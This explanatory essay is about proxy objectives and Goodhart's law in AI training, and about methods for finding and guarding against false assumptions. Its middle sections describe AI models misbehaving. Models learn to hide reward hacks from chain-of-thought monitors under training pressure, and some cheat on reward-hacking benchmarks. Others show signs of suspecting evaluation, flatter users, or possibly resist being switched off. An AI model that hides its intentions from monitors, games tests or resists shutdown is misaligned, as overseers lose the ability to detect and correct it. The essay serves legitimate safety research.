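Neth calls a proxy "locally valid" if raising it near the starting point also raises true utility. Evidence for a proxy usually comes from that region, and it looks just as good after optimisation has moved the system to where the proxy may no longer be valid.

In the example of x and y, the designer has no evidence about values of x above 4. The proxy passes every new test until x reaches 10, so the designer's confidence is probably highest just before the relation reverses. Neth suggests that correlations disappear in this way because maximising a proxy drives the features it omits to their minimum values.

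A proxy can also become less reliable for reasons unrelated to training, such as a change in how people use the model. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI noticed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A thumbs-up is good evidence that a working spreadsheet formula helped, but weaker evidence that encouragement to leave a marriage did, since the consequences may take years to appear. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

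### Pressure on the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers search this text for signs that a model is taking shortcuts, such as passing a test without doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a training run that put pressure directly on the chain of thought.

Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The figures measure different things, and they do not describe Argon itself because they come from a small run that was not part of any production model.

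| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% of its starting level |
| Characteristics of the solutions that are associated with hacking | Rose by 26% of their starting level |
| Reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention, as a share of all reward hacks | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who watched only the reasoning would have seen open discussion of shortcuts fall by 61% and concluded that the model was cheating less. But in the solutions, characteristics associated with hacking rose by 26%. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned in the reasoning, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80.

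The training broke the assumption that a model which takes a shortcut will write about it as often as before. This is an integrity assumption, because the training changed the metric's reading without reducing what the metric was supposed to measure. In a comparable run where the thoughts were no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the other run.

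Developers can put this kind of pressure on the reasoning by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticises a series of such accidents at Anthropic. Redwood worries that after such training, researchers may see a model behave badly and decide that it was unintentional because the reasoning contains no sign of intent. A new model that learns from an older model's reasoning may also learn to leave things out. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on reading the chain of thought, and Redwood does not consider the accidents representative of the company's safety work.

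### Measures kept out of training

Google could see that the reasoning had become misleading because it also examined the solutions. A *held-out measure* is a second measurement of the target that nobody optimises and that does not share the proxy's assumptions. A second thumbs-up count from different users would be separate from the training data, but it would still rely on the assumption that people know what helps them.

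Better checks on a proxy often measure a later stage of the process. A chatbot developer could ask people a month later whether they regret following the advice they received. The school in Texarkana could have set questions that the contractors had never seen, just as the developer of a coding agent can keep some tests hidden. Such measures are usually slower and more expensive than the proxy, but they don't have to cover every reply, because they are only used to check whether the proxy and the target still move together.

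An outside organisation can run a check that the developer would not have thought of. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models to find gaps that the developer might miss. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a more recent example, a reward hacking benchmark from the security startup Gray Swan. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, the lowest rate of any model tested, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. Some other companies' models cheated more than 10% of the time.

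Tests like these also assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Exame reports that OpenAI searched for written signs that six of its models suspected they were being evaluated. Depending on the model, these signs appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes OpenAI examined from real use of Codex, its coding agent. Such suspicions do not prove that a model behaved differently, but they make records of real use a valuable addition to any benchmark.

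### Samples read by experts

A metric covers only what somebody decided to count. Neth points out that developers can use a whole set of proxies and still miss a feature if none of them measures it. GPT-4o passed a very large set of proxies. A person who reads fifty conversations can notice something that has no metric yet, as OpenAI's testers did.

However, expert judgement is hard to use. Interconnects says that people who test an odd model can end up trying to talk themselves into an opinion of it, and that relying on such impressions feels risky. A complaint that a model feels wrong does not show how serious the problem is, and somebody who wants to release the model can easily explain it away. Agreeing beforehand on what happens when testers object probably helps. For example, a company could delay the release until someone has found out what the testers are reacting to and written a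 test for it.

Detecting rare problems also takes large samples. If a fault appears in one conversation in a thousand, a person must read about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes a hypothetical case at OpenAI in which a model reveals unintended goals in 0.1% of its reasoning, and an accidental penalty teaches it to stop revealing them. If the rest of the reasoning stays the same, a score for how informative the reasoning is would stay constant. Redwood thinks that OpenAI's staff may have read enough of the reasoning to rule this out, but that the public evidence does not rule it out.

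### Changing what normally stays constant

Neither experts nor held-out measures can easily identify an influence that never changes. The direct way to find it is to change it on purpose. In the example with x and y, the designer could hold x at 2 and lower y from 10 to 9. The value would fall from 22 to 20, which would show that y matters and that each unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x. The trial gives up two units of value, but it provides information that past records don't contain, however many there are.

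In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used this approach to test whether models disclose what influences their answers. According to Exame, they added hints to test questions, identified cases in which the hint changed the answer, and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 did in 39%. The researchers could not have calculated these figures from ordinary transcripts, because they had to vary the hint to know which answers depended on it. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them, so an unmentioned hint does not always mean that the reasoning is false.

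A developer can test for flattery in a similar way, by writing two replies with the same facts, only one of which agrees with the user's opinion. If users or a reward model consistently score the agreeable reply higher, the ratings depend on something other than accuracy. However, the developer has to suspect a factor before testing it this way. Some changes would also be too dangerous or expensive to try on real people, and a simulation can leave out the factor that matters.

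### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes a strategy called "chill optimization" for people who cannot measure true utility but have some sense of whether things are improving. They build the best proxy they can and start to optimise it. If true utility begins to fall, they stop, look for a better proxy and try again. This prevents a long decline and requires much less information than measuring every feature, but it does not guarantee an improvement, because true utility may fall from the first step. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule has a similar purpose, but it relies on an estimate of how far the proxy and the true reward can differ.

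Neth's strategy depends on people finding out soon enough whether true utility is rising or falling. Suppose the optimiser in the earlier example raises x by one at each step. If the designer sees the effect on value immediately, they stop the optimisation at x = 11, where the value has fallen from 30 to 29. If each effect takes five steps to appear, they stop it at x = 16, where the value is 24. If each effect takes ten steps, x reaches its maximum of 20 before the designer sees any fall.

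The designer also needs to know why the value changed. If things get worse because of a natural disaster or harm caused by somebody else, the optimisation may still be doing good, and stopping it would be a mistake. The designer could also mistakenly continue, because an unrelated improvement can hide damage. In the example, an improvement that added one unit of value at every step would exactly hide the damage after x = 10. Comparing people who use the new system with people who don't can separate these causes, since outside events should affect both groups. OpenAI's A/B test made this kind of comparison, but it would have been more informative if it had measured something other than what users liked.

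Finally, someone must be able to stop optimizing the proxy. In public policy, laws or institutions may require officials to keep pursuing a metric after it has stopped being useful. An AI system might resist being switched off. Neth mentions some evidence of such resistance in current language models, though it is unclear how much of it is role-play. Neth still considers this problem easier than finding an optimal proxy for every situation.

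### Why a held-out measure wears out

When a held-out measure reveals a problem, developers are tempted to add it to the reward, which can work for a while. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that rewarding a model for reasoning that passes a monitor can produce more capable and better aligned agents when optimisation is light. Under enough optimisation pressure, though, models learn to write reasoning that hides their intentions, as the blogger Zvi explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, which discusses the same research. The monitor has then become another proxy, with linking assumptions that optimisation can break, and developers can no longer rely on it to detect the failure.

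In a passage Zvi quotes from the Argon report, Google says that it avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. It uses what they find to remove opportunities for shortcuts from its training environments, instead of penalizing the model for discussing them. Zvi thinks that monitoring is becoming harder anyway, and that indirect pressure may be one reason.

Choosing models by their score on a metric puts indirect optimisation pressure on that metric, even if no model was trained on it. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best held-out score. This is best-of-n sampling with n = 20. If all 20 are equally good and the score has a typical error of 2 points, the winner will score about 3.7 points above its true level on average. The team needs a fresh measurement to find out how good the chosen model is.

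Using the measure only to reject bad models applies less pressure, but a bad model becomes more likely to pass as attempts are repeated. Suppose a check catches nine bad models out of ten, and after each rejection the team retrains with small changes that leave the fault in place. If each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of passing, the chance that a bad model passes within ten attempts is about 65%. The check is much safer if the team looks for the false assumption after each rejection, before retraining.

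## Finding the assumptions before training

A team can start looking for false assumptions as soon as somebody proposes a proxy, before it spends time and compute on training. Some methods need only a written plan and a few hours of discussion, while others need a model to sample from. The chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings is a convenient example. Its satisfaction argument depends on assumptions about prediction, reporting, coverage and judgement.

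### Assumption-based planning

RAND, a nonprofit research institute, developed assumption-based planning around 1990 to help the US Army with long-range plans. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divide the work into five steps:

1. List the important assumptions behind the plan.
2. Identify the ones that could plausibly fail while the plan is in force.
3. Choose *signposts*, events that would show that an assumption is getting weaker.
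4. Find actions that would help to keep the assumption true.
5. Find actions that would prepare for its failure.

The first step is difficult because organisations rarely write their assumptions down. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to ask, for each choice in a plan, what would have to be true for it to be the right one. Choices between real alternatives reveal the most. An army that stresses attack over defence is probably assuming something about the world, but a promise to train excellent soldiers reveals little, since no army would plan to train bad ones. Similarly, a plan to give users' ratings more weight than experts' reviews makes sense only if users can judge a chatbot's replies well enough, while a plan to make the chatbot helpful reveals little about its designers' assumptions.

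RAND calls an assumption important if the plan would have to change significantly without it. The Army's assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was important because the plan depended on them. The Army also expected to fight alongside allies, but this assumption was not important because it would have operated in much the same way without them. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, describes important assumptions as "load-bearing".

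RAND applied the method to a draft of the Army's future doctrine. Its analysts and the doctrine's developers agreed on 23 assumptions, but the documents stated only 15 of them. To find out which might fail, RAND asked 16 experts to imagine waking after 30 years asleep and having to guess the Army's current role. They could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. The questions showed what the experts thought might change, and the artificial setting discouraged them from simply extending current trends. For example, the analysts matched a question about breakthroughs in weapons technology with the assumption about long-range weapons.

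A chatbot team could imagine waking up two years after launch and having to guess whether a thumbs-up still indicates a helpful reply. Someone would probably ask whether people now use the chatbot mainly for personal advice, a change that OpenAI noticed only after the GPT-4o episode. The team could then track the share of conversations about personal matters as a signpost, and review the reward when that share passes a set level.

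A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake, but some assumptions don't have one. Participants in a workshop on the Army's plan tried hard but failed to find a single event that would clearly show the Army turning from world affairs to domestic problems.

The Army case suggests that unstated assumptions deserve the most attention. Dewar and colleagues considered only the unstated assumptions among their published examples arguably important. In his later book, Dewar reports that a typical application finds at least one or two assumptions that are unstated, load-bearing and vulnerable. In late 2000, for example, his team told a manufacturer that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was surprised and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so.

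These are the developers' own accounts of their successes. Dewar acknowledges that it is hard to count the surprises a method has prevented, and the 1993 report says that following a single plan over time proves nothing without a competing plan to compare it with. RAND made no such comparison in the Army case.

Planners also cannot know when their list is complete. One simple check is to give it to a newcomer, with a note saying that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. According to Dewar, newcomers find some of the most critical omissions this way, because they add things that seem obvious to them. Planners should repeat the exercise after changing the plan, since a solution can introduce new assumptions. For example, a company that responds to a competitor by rebuilding its factory may start to depend on stable interest rates.

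### Obstacle analysis

Once a team has a list, it can try to break each item on it. Van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), developed a systematic way to do this. An *obstacle* to a statement G is a condition O for which

{O, Dom} ⊨ not G,

where Dom is what the team knows about the relevant part of the world, and O is consistent with Dom. In other words, an obstacle is something that could really happen and would make the statement false. The search goes as follows:

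1. Write down the negation of the assumption.
2. List the conditions that the assumption needs in order to hold, and ask how each could fail.
3. Discard any failure that is impossible given what the team knows.
4. Break the remaining failures down into causes specific enough for experts to judge how likely and how harmful they are.
5. Change the design to deal with the serious ones.

The paper's main example is a computer system for dispatching ambulances in London, which failed twice in the autumn of 1992. One goal was that an ambulance sent to an incident no more than 11 minutes away would arrive within 11 minutes. This requires the ambulance to stay assigned to the incident and to keep getting closer. The first condition fails if the crew forget or confuse the destination, or if somebody cancels the order. The second fails if the ambulance breaks down, gets stuck in traffic or gets lost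 in an unfamiliar district. An earlier system had reduced the risk of getting lost by sending ambulances only to incidents in their own part of the city. The 1992 system dropped this rule, and its replacement restored it.

For step 4, van Lamsweerde has experts judge each specific cause. In his handbrake example, the air conditioning is a critical obstacle that is very likely to occur on hot summer days, so the designer has to deal with it. Dewar and colleagues use a similar ranking to shorten long lists of assumptions, treating risk as roughly an assumption's importance multiplied by its probability of failing.

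The chatbot's reporting assumption is that people press thumbs-up more often for replies they find more helpful. This holds only if satisfied users stay long enough to press the button, and if people who press it are reacting to how helpful the reply was. The first condition fails when someone copies a working command and leaves without rating the reply. The second fails when someone presses the button because the chatbot asked them to. Requests for a thumbs-up may be very rare in the untrained model's replies, but training would make them more common if they worked. The team should therefore judge how likely an obstacle will be after optimisation, which may differ greatly from how often it occurs now.

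Van Lamsweerde and Letier also define when a list of obstacles is complete. If none of them occurs, the statement must be true:

{not O₁, …, not Oₙ, Dom} ⊨ G.

They stress that this depends on what the team believes about the world. Their example is the popular version of the Warsaw accident, in which the landing logic assumed that an aircraft moving on a runway has turning wheels. They list three obstacles: the wheels are not out, they are blocked, or they are skimming over water. The list is complete if one accepts that the wheels always turn when none of these is true. But in Warsaw the aircraft was rolling on its right wheels while its left wheels were still in the air, a condition not on the list. A team that accepted the premise could have proved its list complete and still missed this condition, which delayed the braking.

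In the London case, the obstacles covered the problems that occurred in 1992 and many that did not. This is weak evidence that the method would have revealed those problems in advance, because the researchers did the analysis years later, using a published inquiry into the failures. They also did not compare their list with what an ordinary review would have produced. The search starts from assumptions that someone has already stated, so it works best after a method that uncovers unstated ones.

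### Causal diagrams

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one thing to another means that the first directly affects the second, so leaving an arrow out is a claim that there is no direct effect. A team can draw the target, the proxy, the system's behaviour and whatever else affects them, then check each pair that has no arrow between them. Eight items make only 28 pairs, so it is practical to check them all.

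For the chatbot, a first drawing might run from the usefulness of a reply to the user's satisfaction, and from there to a thumbs-up. Checking the missing arrows then reveals other routes:

- Flattery affects satisfaction without making the reply more useful.
- A request for a rating affects the button without affecting satisfaction.
- An easy question makes both a useful reply and a satisfied user more likely.
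- A reply that encourages someone to rely on the chatbot may harm them in ways that don't affect their satisfaction at the time.

The last of these is a well-known problem in medicine. In *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) use diagrams to describe two cases in which a surrogate endpoint may mislead. In one, the treatment affects the outcome without going through the surrogate. In the other, the treatment works through an unmeasured variable, and the surrogate is only a sign of that variable. They add that a randomised experiment does not rule out a common cause of the surrogate and the outcome, since it randomises only the treatment.

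The team should also consider what could change the arrows. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) distinguishes changes made by the trained system, such as tampering with a sensor, from changes that come from outside. The team can restrict what the system is able to do to guard against the first kind, and set signposts to detect the second.

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) drew a general diagram of systems that help people make decisions by predicting an outcome. They used it to identify five ways the recorded outcome can mislead.

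| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | The recorded outcome differs systematically from the target | Police re-arrest some reoffenders and miss others |
| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcome | Tutoring helped a pupil pass, so the records don't show that the pupil needed it |
| Selective labels | The outcome is visible only after one of the possible decisions | Nobody can see whether a defendant held in jail would have reoffended on bail |
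| Selection bias | Past decisions left some groups underrepresented in the data | Judges often refused bail to members of one group |
| Confounding | Something unrecorded affected both the decision and the outcome | A social worker acted on details from a phone call |

Guerdan and colleagues exclude generative models and reinforcement learning, but some of these problems occur there too. A chatbot's developer has ratings only for replies that an earlier model gave, and only from users who chose to rate them.

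The same paper recommends a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues devised while studying a system for screening reports of child abuse. The designer imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what concerns remain. For a generative model, the designer would imagine that every reply gets a thumbs-up. Any remaining concern, such as whether the replies are true, points to an assumption that better training on the ratings could not fix.

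Another recommendation is to train a model on one proxy and test how well it predicts other proxies. Good results are some evidence for the proxy, but this check can miss a serious problem. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which was trained to predict cost, did reasonably well on this check despite its racial bias.

Guerdan and colleagues also used their diagram to examine 72 experiments on how people make decisions with the help of AI. In 66 of them, the researchers treated the proxy as identical to the target, assumed that people and the algorithm had the same information, and assumed that decisions did not affect outcomes. This suggests that researchers rarely examine these assumptions. The assumptions were not always false, though. In one of the 66, people estimated the number of jellybeans in a picture, which their answers could not change.

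A diagram does not show which of its assumptions anyone can test. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, make this explicit for a particular proxy. They consider using an AI model to predict heart failure from recordings of the heart's electrical activity (ECGs) made before and after a treatment, and taking the change in predicted risk as the treatment's effect. They prove that this works with a perfect model under six assumptions, which in simplified form are:

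| Assumption | Can data test it? |
|---|---|
| The treated patients' ECGs resemble ECGs in the training data | Yes |
| Once a newer ECG is available, an older one adds no information | Yes |
| The ECG from before treatment is enough to predict what would have happened without it | Yes |
| The treatment is well defined and does not combine several treatments with different effects | No |
| Without treatment, an ECG means the same for these patients as for those in the training data | No |
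| After treatment, an ECG still means the same | No |

The last assumption would be false for a drug that damages the heart in a way that ECGs don't show. High accuracy on untreated patients would not rule this out, so someone has to know how the drug works. If the team cannot justify the assumptions, Dean and colleagues suggest collecting the real outcome for a small number of patients and using it to correct the estimate.

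### Construct validity

Social scientists often have to measure things they can't observe directly, such as personality. They call these things *constructs*, and a measure has *construct validity* if it captures the construct it is meant to. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied these ideas to algorithms. According to Guerdan and colleagues, Jacobs and Wallach argue that fairness is itself a construct, which the usual statistical measures capture only imperfectly.

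On this view, anyone who adopts a proxy has also adopted a *measurement model*, a set of claims about how the proxy relates to the construct. Nobody can learn this model from data in the usual way, because the data do not contain the construct. Researchers instead have to look for several kinds of evidence:

- **Content:** the measure covers all the important parts of the construct.
- **Prediction:** scores predict later results that the construct should affect.
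- **Convergence:** scores agree with other measures of the same construct.
- **Discrimination:** scores agree less with measures of different constructs.

If several benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate to some degree (an example from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). A chatbot team could run a similar check by comparing several models' thumbs-up rates with their accuracy and with how often they agree with users who are wrong. If the thumbs-up rate tracks this agreement more closely than it tracks accuracy, it is a doubtful measure of helpfulness.

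Researchers often publish benchmarks without such evidence. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts examined 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
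| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Concepts with disputed meanings, such as harmlessness, accounted for 47.8% of the definitions. The figures are approximate because reviewers who examined the same article agreed only moderately. But all these articles had passed peer review, so the process often accepted benchmarks without any argument that they measured the right thing. Those benchmarks could still be valid, even if nobody has shown that they are.

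Bean and colleagues also give an example of a hidden range assumption. The American mathematics exam AIME does not allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore does not show how well the model handles awkward numbers.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), including Jacobs and Wallach, tested for convergence and discrimination by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same concept often agreed only weakly. Benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same ability. In some cases, benchmarks with a similar format agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept.

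The most striking result concerned BBQ, a set of questions meant to measure social bias. Its accuracy scores ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks, so a model that merely reasons better could appear less biased. Desai and colleagues note that companies often report this score as their only measure of bias when they release a model. The BBQ result is better evidence for the method than the retrospective ambulance study, because it casts doubt on a measure that companies still rely on. It is not conclusive, since the other bias benchmarks could be faulty or could measure different kinds of bias.

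These checks are good at finding failures of uniformity and disagreements about what the target means. They are less useful for testing causation and integrity, because they usually examine a score before anyone has optimised it. Agreement between measures can also be misleading if they share a false assumption, as when both reward flattery.

### Trial optimisation

A team can also optimize for the proxy before training, by running best-of-n sampling on the existing model with a varied set of prompts. It then mixes the highest-scoring replies with randomly chosen replies to the same prompts and has people read them without knowing which is which. The readers describe the differences they notice, and the team considers whether each one would serve the target.

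Suppose that one reply in a thousand contains a trick that always gets the top score from the proxy, such as inventing a source. Someone who reads one random reply to each of 200 prompts has only an 18% chance of seeing the trick. If they instead generate 64 replies per prompt and read only the one the proxy scores highest, they still read 200 replies, but about 12 of them (6%) will contain the trick.

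Unlike the methods that work on paper, this one can reveal a feature that nobody thought of, and it is especially good for finding problems with range and background. Its main weakness is that it applies much less pressure than reinforcement learning usually does. If the trick occurred in only one reply in a million, the 12,800 replies in this trial would have about a 1.3% chance of containing it, but it might still emerge in longer training. Results from a small model can also be falsely reassuring, as they would have been for the smaller networks in Pan and colleagues' simulations.

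Some of the readers should be experts with time to check the facts, because a well-written false answer will look like a success to someone who doesn't know the subject. Reading single replies will not reveal problems that take months to appear, such as growing dependence on the chatbot.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that a team can detect a dangerous preference in a reward model before optimising against it. But the researchers were looking for flattery from the start, so their results do not show how often readers would notice a problem they had not been told to expect.

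### Conflict cases for written instructions

Some objectives are written instructions, such as a list of principles for a chatbot to follow. These have no score to maximise, but they also rest on assumptions, for example that the principles will not conflict in practice and that everyone who applies them will interpret them the same way.

To test this, a team can have a language model write requests that make it hard to satisfy both principles in each pair. Twenty principles make 190 pairs, so ten requests per pair give 1,900 cases. The team then collects answers from several models or people who have all read the instructions. It reads the cases where the answers differ most and decides whether the instructions contradict each other, leave something out or use a word in two senses.

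For example, the instructions for a tutoring chatbot might require it to answer pupils' questions directly and to help them learn. It can do both when a pupil asks what a word means, but the requirements conflict when a pupil asks for the solution to a homework problem due in ten minutes. If one model gives the solution and another gives a hint, the instructions probably don't settle which response is right, and their author needs to decide what helping means in that case.

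This method finds failures of stable meaning that the author would probably miss when rereading the text, since each principle may look reasonable by itself. But some of the generated cases will be too contrived for any user to produce, and someone has to remove these before drawing conclusions. The method also cannot find a conflict with a principle that nobody wrote down. If the models learned from similar data, they may all make the same mistake, so the team should also read a sample of the cases on which the models agree.

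## Building the assumptions into a reward function

Once a team has identified its linking assumptions, it can document them or build them into the reward function. Building them in can make the system behave more cautiously where the assumptions are in doubt, but each way of doing this relies on a new assumption that also needs checking.

### The written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly, preferably over dirt rather than grass. She writes a reward with dirt and grass in mind, and it works on her test maps. But the reward doesn't cover lava, so if the shortest route on a new map crosses lava, the robot will drive through it.

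Inverse reward design treats the reward that Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants, valid for the maps she was thinking about. The central assumption is that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces behaviour that she would truly value in those situations. In symbols,

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β × E[w · φ]).

Here w̃ is the set of weights that Alice wrote, w is a possible set of true weights, and M is the world she had in mind. The term φ counts the features of a path, such as squares of grass, and E averages over the paths that the robot would take in M if it followed w̃. The number β expresses how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns the formula round, to give the probability of each possible true reward:

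P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M) × P(w).

No path in Alice's test maps crosses lava, so the lava count is always zero and lava's weight has no effect on the formula. The robot therefore remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose that reaching the target earns 10 points and each step subtracts 1. The short route takes four steps, one of them on lava, and the long route takes eight.

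| Possible true value of a lava square | Short route, across the lava | Long route, around it |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −14 | 2 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| +20 | 26 | 2 |

If the three values are equally likely, the short route is worth 6 points on average, so a robot that maximises the average still takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the plan with the best worst case, which is the long route.

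They tested this in small grid worlds. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In the harder tests, the cautious robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still crossed lava less often than a robot that took the reward literally. Both did much worse when the reward relied on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot failed when the classifier mistook lava for the target. The cautious robot had to infer what Alice wanted from the classifier's labels, which was harder than inferring it from the raw numbers.

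This is now a historical result. The method has to solve a planning problem many times to work out what the designer meant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues already considered this a bottleneck in their small test environments. Later researchers kept the idea, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists other cautious rules, such as comparing each outcome with a reference outcome.

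The new assumptions are that the true reward is among the candidates and that the designer's mistakes are random rather than systematic. If Alice consistently forgets the same kind of cost on her test maps, the method will treat her omission as evidence that the cost doesn't matter. The robot also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, just as strongly as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would eventually need to ask the designer questions.

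### A penalty for leaving familiar behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* replaces the designer's intentions with two things that are easier to state. The first is a reference policy, such as typical human driving. A system counts as reward hacking only if it does worse than this policy. The second is r, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward in the situations that the reference policy visits.

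If the correlation really is r, it limits how badly things can go. Measure each gain over the reference policy in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Then

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r.

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. If the new policy takes only actions that together make up half of the reference policy's behavior, in the same proportions, χ² is 1. If those actions make up a fifth, χ² is 4.

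Suppose that r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The method therefore maximises the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ², and the penalty is larger when the correlation is weaker.

RLHF usually penalises KL divergence instead, which can miss rare but extreme behaviour. In both of the earlier examples with heavy-tailed errors, the KL divergence was close to zero but χ² is about 100, so the new penalty would have registered the change. (The guarantee itself would not apply, because it needs a finite variance and that error distribution has none.)

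The method compares the situations that the two policies reach, as well as their actions. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the reference policy action by action, but it left the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single reply, but they differ for an agent that takes many steps.

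The researchers tested several penalties in five environments. The traffic, epidemic and insulin simulations came from Pan and colleagues, but here the insulin proxy was the cost of treatment and the true reward was the patient's health. In the fourth, a robot watered tomatoes, and the proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared watered. The fifth was a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the true reward, and higher is better.

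| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

In every setting, optimising the proxy alone was harmful and the χ² penalty beat the reference policy, though its advantage over the KL penalty was small for the language model. These results overstate how well both penalties would work in practice, because the researchers chose the strength of each using the true reward, which a designer cannot see.

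The method assumes that the stated correlation is correct and that the system should stay close to the reference policy. If typical drivers speed, a system that stays close to their behavior will probably speed too.

### Training against every proxy that fits

Many different true rewards have the same correlation with a given proxy. Liu and colleagues, in their 2026 work on robust optimisation, train a system to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They solve the inner problem exactly. If g is the proxy gain, the lowest possible true gain is

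r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

With r = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 1, this gives 0.8, compared with 0.5 from the earlier formula. The result improves because this formula subtracts g². Here the whole departure from the reference policy went into raising the proxy, so none of it could have caused hidden harm. With χ² = 4, the result is −0.24, almost the same as with the earlier formula.

Liu and colleagues compared this with the χ² penalty in the same five environments. They standardised the rewards so that the reference policy scores zero.

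| Environment | True reward, χ² penalty | True reward, worst-case training | Worst case, χ² penalty | Worst case, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Epidemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Worst-case training gave much better protection in most environments, but it reduced the true reward by a quarter in the traffic environment and by a third for the language model. The enormous negative numbers come from the most damaging rewards the correlation allows, so they are not forecasts.

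The harder problem is choosing r. In traffic, Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. Training with r at 0.3 and 0.4 gave unstandardised true rewards of about −750 and −733, compared with −1,004 for the reference policy. The other seven values did worse than the reference policy, down to −1,428. Those seven results count as reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, even though the method was meant to prevent it. The χ² penalty did better than the reference policy at seven of the nine corresponding settings, though these covered a narrower range of penalties.

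Liu and colleagues chose r = 0.3 by comparing worst-case scores, without using the true reward, and this worked well in traffic. They also suggest estimating r from a sample of situations where someone has measured the target. If 100 independent measurements give a correlation of 0.6, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71, and a cautious designer could use the lower end. But every measurement must come from the reference policy's behaviour, so even a good estimate of r places no limit on the true reward for other behaviour.

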